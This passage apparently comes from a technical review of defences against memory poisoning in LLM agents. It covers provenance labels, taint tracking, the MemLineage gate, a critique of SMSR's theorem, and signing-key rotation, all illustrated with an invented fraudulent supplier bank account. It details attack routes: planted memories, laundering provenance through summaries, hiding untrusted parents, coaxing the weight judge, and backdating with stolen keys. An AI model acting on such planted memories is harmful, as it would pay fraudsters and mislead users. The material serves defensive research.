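In the test closest to the running example, the attacker only chatted with the agent, which then saved the false claim itself. The claim reached the agent's final answer in 65.3% of 150 trials without a defence and 5.3% with SMSR. In a separate comparison, a version of A-MemGuard, an earlier defence, did at least as well as SMSR: 3.8% of attacks succeeded with A-MemGuard and 8.0% with SMSR. This version has the model answer once with memory and once without, and discards the answer that used memory if the two disagree. The questions were about private company rules that the model couldn't have known, so a false rule always caused a disagreement. A true rule presumably would too, and the comparison doesn't include A-MemGuard's accuracy on ordinary questions.

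SMSR's vote can also suppress true memories. A single true memory among 20 candidates reaches a majority of draws only about 10.4% of the time, the same as a single false one. The user in the example stated the £5,000 limit once, so the vote would usually suppress it as well as the false account.

### Can a content filter give a guarantee?

*SMSR* also offers a theorem that no filter can guarantee protection against poisoned memories by looking only at their content. It would rule out a whole family of defences, so its premises deserve a close look. In outline, the argument runs:

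1. The filter sees only the memory's text and the current question, and always makes the same decision about the same pair.
2. The attacker can adapt to the filter and has unlimited computing power.
3. For any question, there is fluent text whose embedding is as close to the question's as the attacker needs.
4. Adding a false claim to a long, relevant text barely changes its embedding.
5. Therefore some false text passes the filter and the model repeats its claim, so no guarantee better than 100% attack success is possible.

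The assumptions about embeddings seem plausible, and they are enough to show that an attacker can defeat a filter that accepts any text similar to the question. But the theorem's conclusion covers every content filter, and none of its premises requires a filter to accept similar text. A filter that rejects every memory meets the theorem's requirements, because it always makes the same decision and uses nothing beyond the text and the question. No false text can pass it, however long the attacker searches. The theorem as stated is therefore false, although this counterexample is useless in practice because it leaves the agent with no memory. Rahman and Kim tested something close to it, an agent that repeated every safety check regardless of what was in its memory. The attack never worked, but the agent also repeated every check it had already done.

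To exclude such cases, the theorem needs a condition that the filter be useful. Requiring it to accept at least one memory would be too weak, because a filter that accepted only preferences about date formats would pass and still be safe from false bank accounts. The condition has to concern text that is valuable when true and harmful when false. A repaired version could assume that:

- the filter accepts a certain text when it is true and the user needs it;
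- the same text could be false while everything the filter sees stays the same;
- a model that receives the text acts on it.

A useful filter has to accept the memory "The supplier's new account is 12345678" when the supplier really has changed banks. If the account belongs to a fraudster, the filter receives the same text and the same question, so it accepts the memory again. This is Alpay and Alpay's two-worlds argument with a filter in place of the verifier, and it needs no assumptions about embeddings or unlimited computing power.

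The argument also applies to filters that accept only some genuine changes. If a filter accepts 80% of genuine account changes, and the fraudster's notices resemble genuine ones in every respect the filter can detect, it will accept 80% of the fraudulent ones too. The operator can lower that figure only by rejecting more genuine changes. The harm depends on how often the model acts on what it receives. In SMSR's chat test, the model did so well under 100% of the time, so the original conclusion about 100% is too strong.

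Rahman and Kim's results suggest that this overlap between true and false text is common. One of their forged notes reads "Source X01 has been processed previously", which an honest agent could easily have written. When notes were scored on how familiar they looked compared with the agent's usual ones, genuine notes scored 0.111–0.286 and reworded forgeries 0.100–0.294. A checklist of suspicious phrases stopped every crude forgery but almost none of the reworded ones. It also blocked about a third of legitimate skips, because some genuine notes used the same phrases.

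*SMSR* concludes that a defence must record provenance when the agent writes a memory. The repaired argument supports a slightly different conclusion, that the software needs evidence that differs depending on whether the memory is true or false. A tag provides that evidence when the false memory comes from an outsider without the key. It doesn't help with the false bank account, because the server would have tagged a genuine change in the same way.

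### Evidence from beyond the text

For claims about the agent's own actions, the software can keep that evidence itself. Rahman and Kim's defence keeps a separate log that only the trusted code carrying out the actions can write to. When the agent proposes to skip a safety check, the software looks for a log entry showing that the agent did that check on that item. With this defence, the attack failed in every trial, and no legitimate skips were blocked. The log protects only decisions that the software checks against it. An entry also permits skips indefinitely, even if the data has since changed, so Rahman and Kim recommend an expiry date or a fresh check. The log would have no entry for a supplier's change of bank, because that happens outside the agent's systems.

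The channel through which information arrived can be evidence of its authority. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a design in which the user and trusted tools can direct actions but outside emails and webpages cannot, even after the agent has paraphrased them. Before the agent could pay into an account it learned about from an email, either two independent trusted sources, such as an internal supplier register and the bank, would have to confirm the account, or the user would have to approve that specific payment. Further copies of the email would not count as confirmation. Either requirement should stop the September payment.

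Louck checked the rule in all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found no violations. Louck also presents a theorem that gates based on content always fail. As worded, it has the same gap as SMSR's theorem, since a gate that refuses every action never allows a harmful one. The rule relies on the software labelling each channel correctly, so the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found would be a problem, because they place the attacker's words in the user's own message box.

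Strict rules about sources can also make a memory much less useful. Li and colleagues compared Louck's rule with their own, which assigns each claim a level based on what its source may establish. At the lowest level, the agent may report the claim but not act on it, so the accounts agent could say which account the email gave but could not pay into it. They tested both rules on four models, counting an attack as successful if the agent's answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory. Louck's rule held attack success to 0.5–2.7%, but the agent correctly recalled only 2–10% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember. With Li and colleagues' rule, attack success was 1.5–6.2% and recall was 83–86%.

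Louck, by contrast, reports no loss of legitimate use. The two studies may have measured different things. Louck's design restricts only consequential actions and lets ordinary answers draw on outside material, while Li and colleagues scored the answers.

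## Tracing memories the agent derived from other memories

A rule about sources, such as Louck's, works only while the software has a record of where each memory came from. The software can record the source when an email arrives, but the agent then rewrites what it stores, and each rewrite is a new memory with the agent as its author. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) separates source memories, which the agent received, from derived memories, which it wrote. In the paper's example, Alice tells the agent her new door code on Monday. The agent summarises Monday's messages that evening and uses the summary on Tuesday to write a weekly profile. Checking the profile requires tracing it back through the summary to what Alice said.

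### How an outside origin disappears

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe what goes wrong when nobody can trace a memory to its source. In their example, a webpage tells the agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up monitoring. The agent's summary records this as "user workflow memory", so in a later session the agent mistakes the webpage's instruction for the user's habit. If the agent signs the summary, the signature is valid because the agent did write it.

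In one experiment, six small models wrote memories under a prompt that asked for helpful notes and did not mention tracking sources. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents. In 95.8–100% of the malicious cases, the memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. With Qwen2.5-3B, 99.0% of memories lost their origin this way, but the attack worked only 8.3% of the time. An agent can therefore behave well in the next session and still hold a memory with a false origin. The models are old, and current ones may do better.

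Writing the source into the memory's text did not help on its own. In another set of 30 attacks on Qwen2.5-3B, 29 succeeded with readable notes about the source and 26 without them.

Information-flow control is an older method from computer security for this kind of problem. The software attaches a label such as "untrusted" to a piece of data and copies the label to everything computed from it, which is known as tainting. The software can track a value as it moves between variables in an ordinary program, but this is much harder with a language model. A summary may share no words with the original, and an email can change which tool the agent calls without any of the email's text reaching that tool.

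Tracing can also fail when a memory outlasts the session that created it. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that Fides, an information-flow system for agents, loses its labels when a session ends. Their system, NeuroTaint, reads the agent's logs and builds a graph of sources, memories and actions that persists across sessions. If no text was copied from a suspected source, NeuroTaint replaces that source with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have taken the action.

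NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 on a benchmark of 400 scenarios, against 0.522 for Fides. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed flows and false alarms. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for, which probably widens the gap. NeuroTaint works after the event, so it could help explain the September payment in the invented example but not stop it.

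### What MemLineage adds to an entry

MemLineage, the design by Ouyang and Hou, stores the label in the signed memory itself, so it survives the end of a session. There are four labels, numbered so that a higher number means less trust:

- 0, Trusted: for example, something the user said.
- 1, Derived-Trusted: the agent wrote it from trusted entries.
- 2, Derived-Untrusted: the agent wrote it from at least one untrusted entry.
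- 3, External: a webpage, an outside document or a message from a stranger.

Each entry also lists its parents, meaning the entries that were in the model's context window when it wrote this one, and gives each parent a weight from 0 to 1. The writer's signature covers the text, the label and the weights, so changing a label from 3 to 0 breaks the signature. Ouyang and Hou note that NeuroTaint's labels have no such protection.

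When the software deletes an entry, it keeps the entry's hash in the append-only log and adds a marker identifying the entry and the reason for the deletion. An attacker therefore could not secretly delete the email that a bad summary was based on and make the summary look as if it had no source.

The weights can be set in three ways. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1.0. Another uses a second language model to estimate how much each parent influenced the new text. The third calculates the influence from the attention values inside the model, which requires access to the model's parameters. Ouyang and Hou leave testing this third method to later work.

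### How the label spreads and what the gate does with it

The label of a new entry c is the worst label among its strong parents, where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses:

label(c) = max of label(p), over all parents p with weight(p, c) > τ

Suppose τ is 0.30 and the agent writes a note from two parents: a user's message (label 0, weight 0.9) and an outside email (label 3, weight 0.8). Both weights are above τ, so the note gets label 3. If the email's weight were 0.2, the email wouldn't count and the note would get label 0.

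Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain starts at an untrusted entry and every link is above the threshold, the last entry is untrusted too. The proof proceeds link by link, showing that each link above the threshold gives the next entry a label of at least 2. The proof takes the link weights as given, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the method that sets them.

When the agent retrieves an entry, the software checks the signature against a registry of writers' public keys, checks that the entry is in the log, and places the text in the context window between tags that show its label. If the agent then proposes a sensitive action, such as a payment, a gate outside the model looks up the entries that the action's details came from. If an untrusted entry supplied the account number, the gate can:

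- refuse the payment;
- ask the user;
- remove the entry and let the agent try again;
- replace the number with one from a source that has authority over it, such as a trusted bill.

The agent can still answer the question "which account did the email give?", because answering it involves no sensitive action.

### Results

Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with two baselines, one with no defence and one with the signatures and the log but no parent links. They counted an attack as successful if the sensitive action went through.

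| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker plants an entry under an unregistered key | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| The attacker gets a poisoned "experience" stored under the agent's own key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises untrusted text and signs the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

This pattern is expected, since a signature identifies the writer and the agent is the writer in the last two rows. But the outcomes are scripted, because the test harness uses code in place of a language model and gives every link a weight of 1.0. A thousand reruns gave identical results, which confirms that the code is deterministic but doesn't measure how often an attack would work on a real agent.

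Ouyang and Hou also ran small trials with live models. In one session the model saved a summary of an outside vendor's document to memory, and in the next it retrieved only the summary.

| Model | No defence (95% interval) | MemLineage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 20 trials each | 25% (11–47%) | 0% (0–16%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 10 trials each | 20% (6–51%) | 0% (0–28%) |

A third model, GPT-5.2, never attempted the action under any condition. With so few trials, the GPT-5.4 mini result could easily be luck. If MemLineage made no difference, both successful attacks would still fall in the undefended group about 24% of the time. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the figure is about 2%. The design is a better reason to expect no successful attacks, because once the software has recorded the document as a parent with weight 1.0, the gate refuses the action whatever the model proposes. These trials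 mostly confirm that the parts are connected properly. They don't show whether a judge model would assign sensible weights.

An agent can block an attack and still fail to complete the user's task. On six banking tasks from AgentDojo, with an agent set up to trust instructions in tool output, every attack worked without a defence and none worked with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six original tasks when the gate only refused, and four when the gate replaced the attacker's values with trusted ones. The trusted values came from the benchmark's record of the correct bill. A company would need a real source for them, such as its bank's invoice data, and would have to label that source correctly.

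### When the links weaken

To see what happens over a long chain, Ouyang and Hou scripted a judge that grows less confident at each step. The weight of the kth link is 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1):

| Link | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.900 | 0.630 | 0.441 | 0.309 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.106 | 0.074 |

With a threshold of 0.30, the untrusted label passes through the fourth link but not the fifth. The fifth entry has no strong parent, so the rule labels it Trusted, along with anything the agent later writes from that entry alone. Raising the threshold makes the rule less strict, because it discards more links.

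The paper's recommendation for chains of five links is sound but imprecise. The paper recommends a threshold of 0.10 or less in its introduction, but less than 0.10 in a later passage. That passage also says the label is lost at thresholds above 0.30, although the paper's test grid shows it is already lost at exactly 0.30. The label survives five links at any threshold below 0.216. The recommended threshold is presumably lower than necessary because the grid contains no thresholds between 0.10 and 0.30. The grid also omits chains of four links, where 0.30 would only just work. A threshold of 0.10 is not safe for longer chains, because the label is lost at the eighth link.

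The schedule is an assumption, and real chains may not fade this way. A weight describes how much one entry influenced the next, not how much of the original email remains. If the fifth summary nearly copies the fourth, a good judge should give that link a high weight, however old the email is.

A single link can also be weak from the start. A summary of thirty emails depends little on any one of them, but a fraudster needs only one line with an account number. Ouyang and Hou tested a version of this by giving the untrusted parent a weight of 0.20 alongside trusted parents with higher weights. The attack succeeded with a threshold of 0.30.

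Some details of the judge make missed links more likely. It reads at most 2,000 characters of each parent and considers at most 20 parents, so it could miss an account number at the end of a long email. It also reads the attacker's text, which could include an instruction to give a low score. The software presents that text as quoted data, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If the connection to the judge fails, the software assigns a low weight, which the paper describes as triggering safety. But under the label rule, a low weight is unsafe unless it still exceeds the threshold.

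For bank details, exact matching might work better than a judge. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, link a tool's output to a later tool call when a distinctive string, such as a web address or file name, appears in both. They do this to improve search, not security, and the strings they match don't include account numbers. But an account number has to be copied exactly for a payment to arrive, so rewording can't hide it. An attacker could get around the matching by planting the number in pieces for the agent to assemble, a gap Louck acknowledges in a related setting.

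### Entries with no strong parent

Ouyang and Hou describe trusting an entry with no strong parent as conservative, because the software doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor. Later in the paper, they concede that it is also the most permissive choice for the gate. This second point matters more, because anyone who can hide a link to an untrusted parent can make a memory trusted. In their test, an agent that wrote a note without declaring its untrusted parent got the sensitive action past the gate.

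This could also happen by accident. When the agent doesn't declare parents, the software takes them from the most recent retrieval. If the agent reads the supplier's email, looks up something else and then writes its note, the software may record only the second item as a parent.

The alternative is to fail closed, which means refusing when evidence is missing. A strict setting that refused sensitive actions based on parentless memories stopped the undeclared-parent attack. It also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the user had directly told the agent to send an email, because a user's instruction starts the chain and so has no parents.

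A sensible compromise would be to trust a parentless entry only if it was signed with the user's key, which would leave the agent's parentless entries untrusted. MemLineage already records who wrote each entry, so this should be easy to add. It would fail if the software signed the agent's own summaries with the user's key, as happened in the paper's two-session test.

Louck tested both defaults on three models, using a separately written gate modelled on MemLineage. When the gate trusted entries without clear provenance, attacks through the agent's summaries succeeded 78% of the time. Failing closed cut this to 0% but blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was unclear. Louck assumes that summarising breaks the link between a summary and its parents, so the 78% applies to a gate that has already lost that link. Giving every parent a weight of 1.0 would normally keep it.

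With either default, an attacker could get content passed on by a trusted tool 74% of the time. The parent link in that case is genuine and leads to a trusted source. Louck's remedy is to give a tool's output the least trusted label of anything the agent passed into the call. This catches a tool that repeats untrusted input from the agent, but it would miss the false account if a clerk had already typed it into the supplier register.

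A system that fails closed blocks more legitimate actions when labels go missing more often. Xu and colleagues built a defence that fails closed and removed 20% of its provenance data. The defence let no unauthorised action through, but the agent completed only 81.4% of the legitimate actions that users had confirmed.

### Coarser defences and what they give up

An operator could skip the links and refuse every sensitive action while anything untrusted is in the context window. This approach, coarse taint, did as well as MemLineage on the scripted attacks and harmless workflows. They differed on 13 further cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, such as a real bill next to a stranger's note. Coarse taint allowed none of the actions in these cases. MemLineage's gate blocked the attacker's values in all 13 and still let nine of the actions go through.

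That advantage came from the gate, which checks each detail of an action separately. With all weights at 1.0, MemLineage is also coarse when it writes a memory, because it treats everything in the context window as a full parent. Ouyang and Hou have not yet measured whether weights from a real judge would make the agent more useful.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) gives better evidence on the burden of tracing. It tested six current models as a simulated back-office assistant over 60 sessions. Once the model had read an outside document, the software labelled any memory it wrote later in that session as untrusted. An untrusted memory could not start an action until the user confirmed it, and it expired after 20 sessions. Without a defence, between 2% and 93% of planted items later caused a wrong action, depending on the model. With the defence, none did on five of the models, and 4.7%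 did on Llama 4 Maverick, all because the simulated user approved a bad request.

With no attacker present, the defence reduced the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user from 89–100% to 86% for all six models. The figure is the same for each model because Motwani's workload had 105 such requests and 15 legitimate facts from outside, and each fact required one exchange with the user the first time the agent needed it. A company whose suppliers rarely change their details would need to involve the user much less often. The security figures are more favourable to the defence than these completion figures, because the attacks were fixed templates that did not adapt to it.

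Coarse labels can do much more harm when memories are merged. In a version where the models were shown the labels but nothing enforced them, the software merged trusted and untrusted entries on the same topic. The user's own answers then became untrusted and expired, and the three most careful models asked for them again. Their rate of unprompted completion fell to 70–75%. Motwani also cites an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which giving each merged memory the worst label among its sources cut task success to about 5%.

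Xu and colleagues avoid this by labelling each claim instead of each memory. If a summary contained both the user's spending limit and an emailed account number, the limit would be labelled trusted and the account number untrusted. Their defence blocked every attack in the main tests and allowed every legitimate action. However, each legitimate action came with a recorded confirmation from the user, so the tests don't show how often real users would have to confirm something.

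The bluntest option is to stop the agent from reading its memories. Leong (2026) tested this as Memory Sandbox in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*. The agent could still save memories and list their names, but not retrieve their contents. On eight of nine open-weight models, this cut the attack's success rate from at least 97.5% to zero. The ninth model gave the reverse result once, but Leong could not reproduce it.

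But the original malicious document stayed in the agent's reference library, and some models went back to it. In a separate test with hosted models, the attack still succeeded in 39 of 40 runs on Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 on gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 on GLM-5. Leong did not measure how the defence affects tasks that need memory. In Ouyang and Hou's harness, a similar setup blocked all four harmless workflows along with the attacks.

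Leong also tried a milder filter that lets the agent read its memories but strips out forwarding instructions and any email address the user has not just mentioned. It cut attack success from 100% to 0% on three models. An attacker could probably defeat it by encoding the address.

### The false bank account

In the invented example, MemLineage would label the supplier's email External on 12 January. The agent's note about the new account would have the email as a parent with a weight of 1.0, so it would be External too. On 20 September, the gate would find that the account number came from this note and refuse the payment or ask the user. The new signing key and new model don't change the label, but the software must still be able to check January's signature. The user's £5,000 limit has no untrusted parent, so it stays Trusted.

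Weights from a judge could give a very different result. Suppose the agent rewrites its supplier notes at the end of every month and the weights follow the 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1) schedule. The January note is the first link and the rewrite at the end of January is the second. With a threshold of 0.30, the account becomes Trusted at the end of April. With the recommended 0.10, it becomes Trusted at the end of July, seven weeks before the payment. To keep it from becoming Trusted before September, the threshold would have to be below 0.052. For an agent that keeps memories for months, giving every parent a weight of 1.0 and asking the user more often seems safer.

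A supplier's genuine change of bank would get the same External label, so somebody would have to confirm the account either way. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer when the agent asked an open question, but a real user might read the number back from the fraudulent email. In that design, a confirmed value becomes the user's own statement and no longer expires, so one careless approval would give the false account the user's authority for every later payment.

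## Checking old signatures after the key has changed

In the invented example, the gate can stop the September payment only if it can rely on a label that the agent's software signed on 12 January. The company replaced that signing key on 1 April. How far the gate can still rely on the old signature depends on why the company replaced the key and what it kept.

### Retired, expired, stolen or broken

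A company may retire a key on schedule, let its certificate expire, or find that somebody has stolen the key. Researchers may also break the algorithm the key relies on. These events affect existing signatures very differently, but software that drops the old key treats them all alike.

| Event | Signatures already made | What a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The company retires the key | Good, if the signer made them while the key was in use | The old public key and its dates of use |
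| The certificate expires | Good, if the signer made them before it expired | The old certificate and evidence of the signing date |
| Somebody steals the private key | Suspect, whatever date they carry | Evidence that a signature existed before the theft |
| Somebody breaks the algorithm | Suspect, for every key that uses it | Evidence from before the break that doesn't rely on the broken algorithm |

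Retiring a signing key is routine. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft of US federal guidance, suggests using a private signing key for one to three years and then destroying it. The public key can stay in use for several years longer. Barker and Barker see little risk in this because nobody can sign anything with a public key.

A key can stay in use after its certificate expires, because the issuer can renew the certificate for the same key. A web browser checks whether a site's certificate is valid today, which is the right check for a live connection. Verifying a memory signed in January instead requires checking whether the certificate was valid then.

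A stolen key makes all its signatures suspect, while old signatures from a superseded or retired key remain valid, as Neal explains in *Key Superseded signature type*, a message to the mailing list for the OpenPGP signing standard. Under draft wording in *I-D Action*, another message to the list, a revocation with no stated reason counts the same as a theft. This caution is sensible, but a company that revokes its key at every rotation without giving a reason would cast doubt on all its old memories. Barker and Barker treat even a suspected theft as a compromise, although an operator can first suspend the key while it investigates.

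If somebody breaks the signature algorithm, attackers can forge signatures without stealing the private key, and a new key for the same algorithm is no safer than the old one. A later section covers the remedy, which is to renew the evidence before the break.

### Discarding old memories or signing them again

The simplest way to handle key rotation is to stop accepting anything that depends on the old key, as *SMSR* does. Someone who steals the old key can then no longer get memories past the check. The paper calls this benefit "forward secrecy", but that term usually means that past encrypted messages stay secret after a key leaks, and SMSR's tags don't hide anything.

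If a verifier accepts only the current key, how long a memory stays verifiable depends on when the agent stored it. With quarterly rotation, a memory from 2 January can be verified for about three months, and one from 31 March for a day. An operator who wants to keep memories for longer may rotate keys less often, which gives anyone who steals a key more time to use it.

Barker and Barker allow a MAC key to make tags for up to two years and then check old ones for up to three more years. But anyone who steals the key in those three years can alter a memory and compute a matching tag. With digital signatures, the company could destroy the private key on 1 April and keep only the public key to check old signatures. That seems a strong reason to prefer signatures for memories that will need checking after the key changes.

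A company could instead re-sign every old memory with the new key. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Ouyang and Hou report that MemLineage adds less than a millisecond per operation, and at that rate a million memories would take under 17 minutes.

However, the new signature shows only that the holder of the April key had this text in April or later. It doesn't show what the text said in January. Suppose somebody with access to the database changes the user's limit from £5,000 to £50,000 in March. Checking the January signature would reveal the change. If the re-signing program doesn't check old signatures first, it will sign the £50,000 version and overwrite the January signature, leaving no sign of the edit in the memory. Even if the program does check, a later auditor has no way to confirm that.

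The company should therefore keep the old signature and have the new one cover it, along with the text, the date of re-signing and the result of the check. An auditor can then repeat the January check with the January public key. The old signature is also needed in MemLineage because each log entry is a hash of a memory's identifier and its signature. The new signature won't match the January log entry, so without the old one nobody could show that the memory was in the log before April.

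Re-signing can also change the apparent author. If the user signed the £5,000 limit with their own key and the company re-signs everything with the agent's key, an auditor sees only the agent's signature on the limit. The user may have left the company by then and be unable to sign again. After a key theft, re-signing can do harm because it gives any memory the thief forged a valid signature from a key that wasn't stolen.

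### Keeping a history of keys

A key history lists each signer's public keys, when each was in use, and why its use ended. An auditor with a preserved signature from January can use the history to find the accounts agent's key from that month.

A list of public keys is useful for checking old signatures only if nobody can change it unnoticed. Ouyang and Hou say that mistakes early in development shaped the rules for MemLineage's public-key registry. The registry now rejects a second registration of the same identifier instead of silently overwriting the first key, and changing a key requires a separate key-update call. Without these rules, a partly trusted host could link a registered identifier to an attacker's key and pass off old memories as the attacker's work. The attacker could also sign new memories that would verify under the agent's identifier.

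Refusing to replace a key silently doesn't by itself preserve the old one. If the update call overwrites the old key without keeping a dated copy, every memory from before the rotation will fail its signature check. MemLineage drops memories that fail, so the result would be the same as in SMSR.

*MutMem* links each signature to a signer epoch, the period in which one key has authority to sign. When the system changes how readily it retrieves a memory, the database accepts the change only if the signature matches its stated epoch and that epoch is active and unrevoked. When the agent later recalls the memory, the software checks the signer's certificates and the timing of any revocation, so it can check a January signature against the January key even if the key has since changed. In tests on an isolated database, the verifier detected a record with an out-of-date epoch.

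An attacker who replaces the database and every copy of the key history can present a forgery in which everything matches. *MutMem* acknowledges this and says verifiers need trusted copies of the key epochs from outside the system.

*Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* (Maniatis, Giuli and Baker, 2001) addresses a harder case, in which the signer and the certificate issuer may both have disappeared. Storing the public key with the document isn't enough, because the verifier also needs a certificate for that key and the issuer's key to check the certificate. The issuer's key, in turn, is certified only by the issuer itself.

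Their design, called Prokopius, archives dated public keys on a few hundred computers that independent organisations run. Once somebody registers an identity, the network tracks its keys in rounds of about two days:

1. Each computer fetches the current certificate for every registered identity and compares it with the archived one.
2. The computers tell each other about any changes and agree on which to accept. The agreement holds as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty or dishonest.
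3. They add the new certificates to the archive and jointly sign a single hash that covers all of it.

A verifier can later look up which key an identity had on a given date. It gets either the key with a proof, or a proof that the archive wasn't tracking that identity at the time. The computers sign a new hash every round, so verifiers never have to rely on an old signature from Prokopius itself.

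In simulations with 148 computers, of which up to 49 could be faulty, rounds of a couple of days were feasible even in the worst case. The archive preserves whatever key the issuer published, including a wrong one. Its dates are only as precise as the length of its rounds, and it might miss a key that the issuer replaced within two days. A single company wouldn't need a network this large to keep track of its agents' keys. It could deposit a dated list with an outside party each time it rotates keys.

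Some agent software already rotates its keys, but for a purpose that doesn't require a long history of keys. Bernstein, a program that coordinates AI agents, signs agent cards, which are documents that identify agents to other agents. According to Bernstein's *Persistent agent-card keystore*, rotation moves the old keys to a dated archive folder, and the program publishes the old public key for another 24 hours by default. This is enough for cards, because other agents can fetch a new one. If memories relied on the same arrangement, an outside auditor who checked a January memory in September would find only the current key.

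Two other features would also cause trouble in a long-term key history. The archive keeps the old private key, which Barker and Barker say the owner must destroy. And under the instructions, operators who suspect a theft must rotate the key and then replace the recorded rotation date with an earlier one, so that the program stops publishing the old key at once. This works, but it leaves a false date in the record, although the folder's name still shows the true one. Recording the suspected theft in a separate field would avoid the problem.

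### Signing in September with a January date

Keeping old public keys allows a forgery that discarding them would prevent. Suppose the company forgot to delete a backup of the January private key, and a thief finds it in September. The thief writes a memory that reads "The user has raised the payment limit to £50,000", dates it 15 January and signs it. The verifier looks up the key for 15 January, confirms that its certificate was valid that day, and accepts the signature.

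The date inside the signed memory doesn't help, because the thief wrote it. The timestamps in MemLineage and SMSR have the same weakness. Barker (2009) states the rule in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* that a signing time in a message gives no assurance unless there is reason to trust its accuracy. NIST (2025) has proposed withdrawing that document because other standards bodies now have fuller guidance on timestamps, but it doesn't dispute the rule in its proposal.

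Destroying every copy of the private key on 1 April would have prevented the forgery. But it's hard to prove to an auditor that no copy survives, and Barker and Barker warn that simple deletion may not fully erase a key. A database can help by checking the key when it writes a change. MutMem's database would refuse a change signed under a revoked epoch, whatever date the change carried, but a thief who can edit the stored data directly could avoid that check. A timestamp from an independent service is better, because a thief in September can't obtain one for January.

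### Theft that nobody has reported yet

A verifier can't resolve every case, even when an independent service has timestamped every signature. Suppose instead that the thief copies the January key on 10 February, while it is still in use, and the company discovers and reports the theft on 1 April.

| Independent timestamp | What a verifier can conclude |
|---|---|
| Before 10 February | The thief didn't make the signature |
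| From 10 February to 1 April | Either the agent or the thief made it |
| After 1 April | The verifier should reject it |

Maniatis and colleagues point out that a thief's use of a key before anyone reports the theft is indistinguishable from the owner's. The thief applies the same formula with the same key as the owner. Ed25519, the signature scheme that MemLineage and MutMem use, always gives the same signature for the same key and data. Only other evidence, such as a log of the agent's sessions, could show who made a given signature.

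If the agent stores 20 memories a day, about 1,000 genuine ones from those 50 days become suspect, along with any that the thief added. If the company doesn't know when the theft happened, it has to use the last date it is sure the key was safe, which might be the day it created the key.

The same uncertainty can help a dishonest signer. Maniatis and colleagues give the example of someone who signs a contract and later escapes it by claiming that the key was stolen. A user could make the same claim about an instruction that turned out badly. Maniatis and colleagues argue that a timestamp from before any reported key change makes such a claim much harder to sustain. The timestamp can't rule out an earlier theft that nobody had noticed.

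Shorter key lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key. If nobody notices the theft, a thief can use a key that is replaced quarterly for at most about 90 days, and one that is replaced daily for at most a day. Barker and Barker use similar reasoning to suggest key lifetimes. They say the choice between one year and two depends mainly on the greater chance that somebody will gain access to the key over two years, and less on the strength of the cryptography.

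This limit holds only if verifiers have independent evidence of when memories were signed and the thief cannot obtain the next key. Without that evidence, the thief can back-date memories into the key's period of use indefinitely. Barker and Barker describe renewing certificates by having the owner sign the request for the new key with the current one. A thief who has the current key might therefore be able to request its successor, unless the issuer's other checks prevent it. Maniatis and colleagues recommend using separate keys for signing documents and for communicating with the certificate system.

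### Certificates that last for minutes

Software publishers now use signing certificates that expire within minutes. Sigstore, an open-source project, provides the services for this, and Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes an experimental use of them to sign agent cards:

1. The automated process that builds the agent proves its identity with a login token from GitHub, the site that hosts the code.
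2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate issuer, checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid for minutes.
3. The build process signs the card, together with a record of the source code behind it.
4. Rekor, an append-only log, records the signature and the certificate.
5. The build process discards the private key.

By the time anyone checks the card, the certificate has usually expired, so the verifier checks that a timestamp from another service falls within the certificate's short lifetime, as Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains. In the older approach, certificates last months or years, and the signer has to re-sign periodically. Ali and Goundan add in *It's ten o'clock, do you know where your private keys are?* that short lifetimes remove the need for complicated revocation rules.

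This practice is already common in software distribution. According to Sigstore, package services adopted its signed records in May 2024 (Homebrew), November 2024 (PyPI) and January 2025 (Maven Central), and NVIDIA adopted them for signing AI models in July 2025.

Memories would need a slightly different arrangement, because an agent may store them all day, whereas a build process signs one card per build. The agent's software could request a certificate at the end of each session and sign one Merkle root that covers all the memories from that session. A thief who later found the private key couldn't use it to back-date memories, because they couldn't get a timestamp from the few minutes when the certificate was valid.

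An attacker who takes over the build process or, in the version for memories, the agent's login can obtain valid certificates for as long as the takeover lasts. Red Hat's claim that this approach leaves "nothing to leak" therefore goes too far. By checking the log, the owner at least has a chance to notice signatures it didn't make.

Red Hat's software also accepts cards without a Sigstore signature, even when the operator has turned enforcement on, so that older cards keep working. An attacker who can replace a card could therefore leave the signature out. A memory store that accepted unsigned entries from before it adopted signing would have the same gap, unless it kept a fixed list of those entries.

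Short-lived certificates make the key history much shorter but don't eliminate it. Instead of a long list of the agent's own keys, the verifier needs the public keys that Fulcio, Rekor and the timestamping service were using on the relevant date. Those keys change too. For example, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that verification software would receive a new public key for the redesigned log. A company that stores a January memory with its Sigstore evidence should therefore also store the keys those services were using in January.

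## Proving that a record existed by a certain date

A thief who has the January private key can sign a memory in September and date it 15 January. To catch this, a verifier needs a date that the signer couldn't choose. Proof of existence provides one. It is evidence that particular data existed by a certain moment, usually from an outside service that received a hash of the data at that moment.

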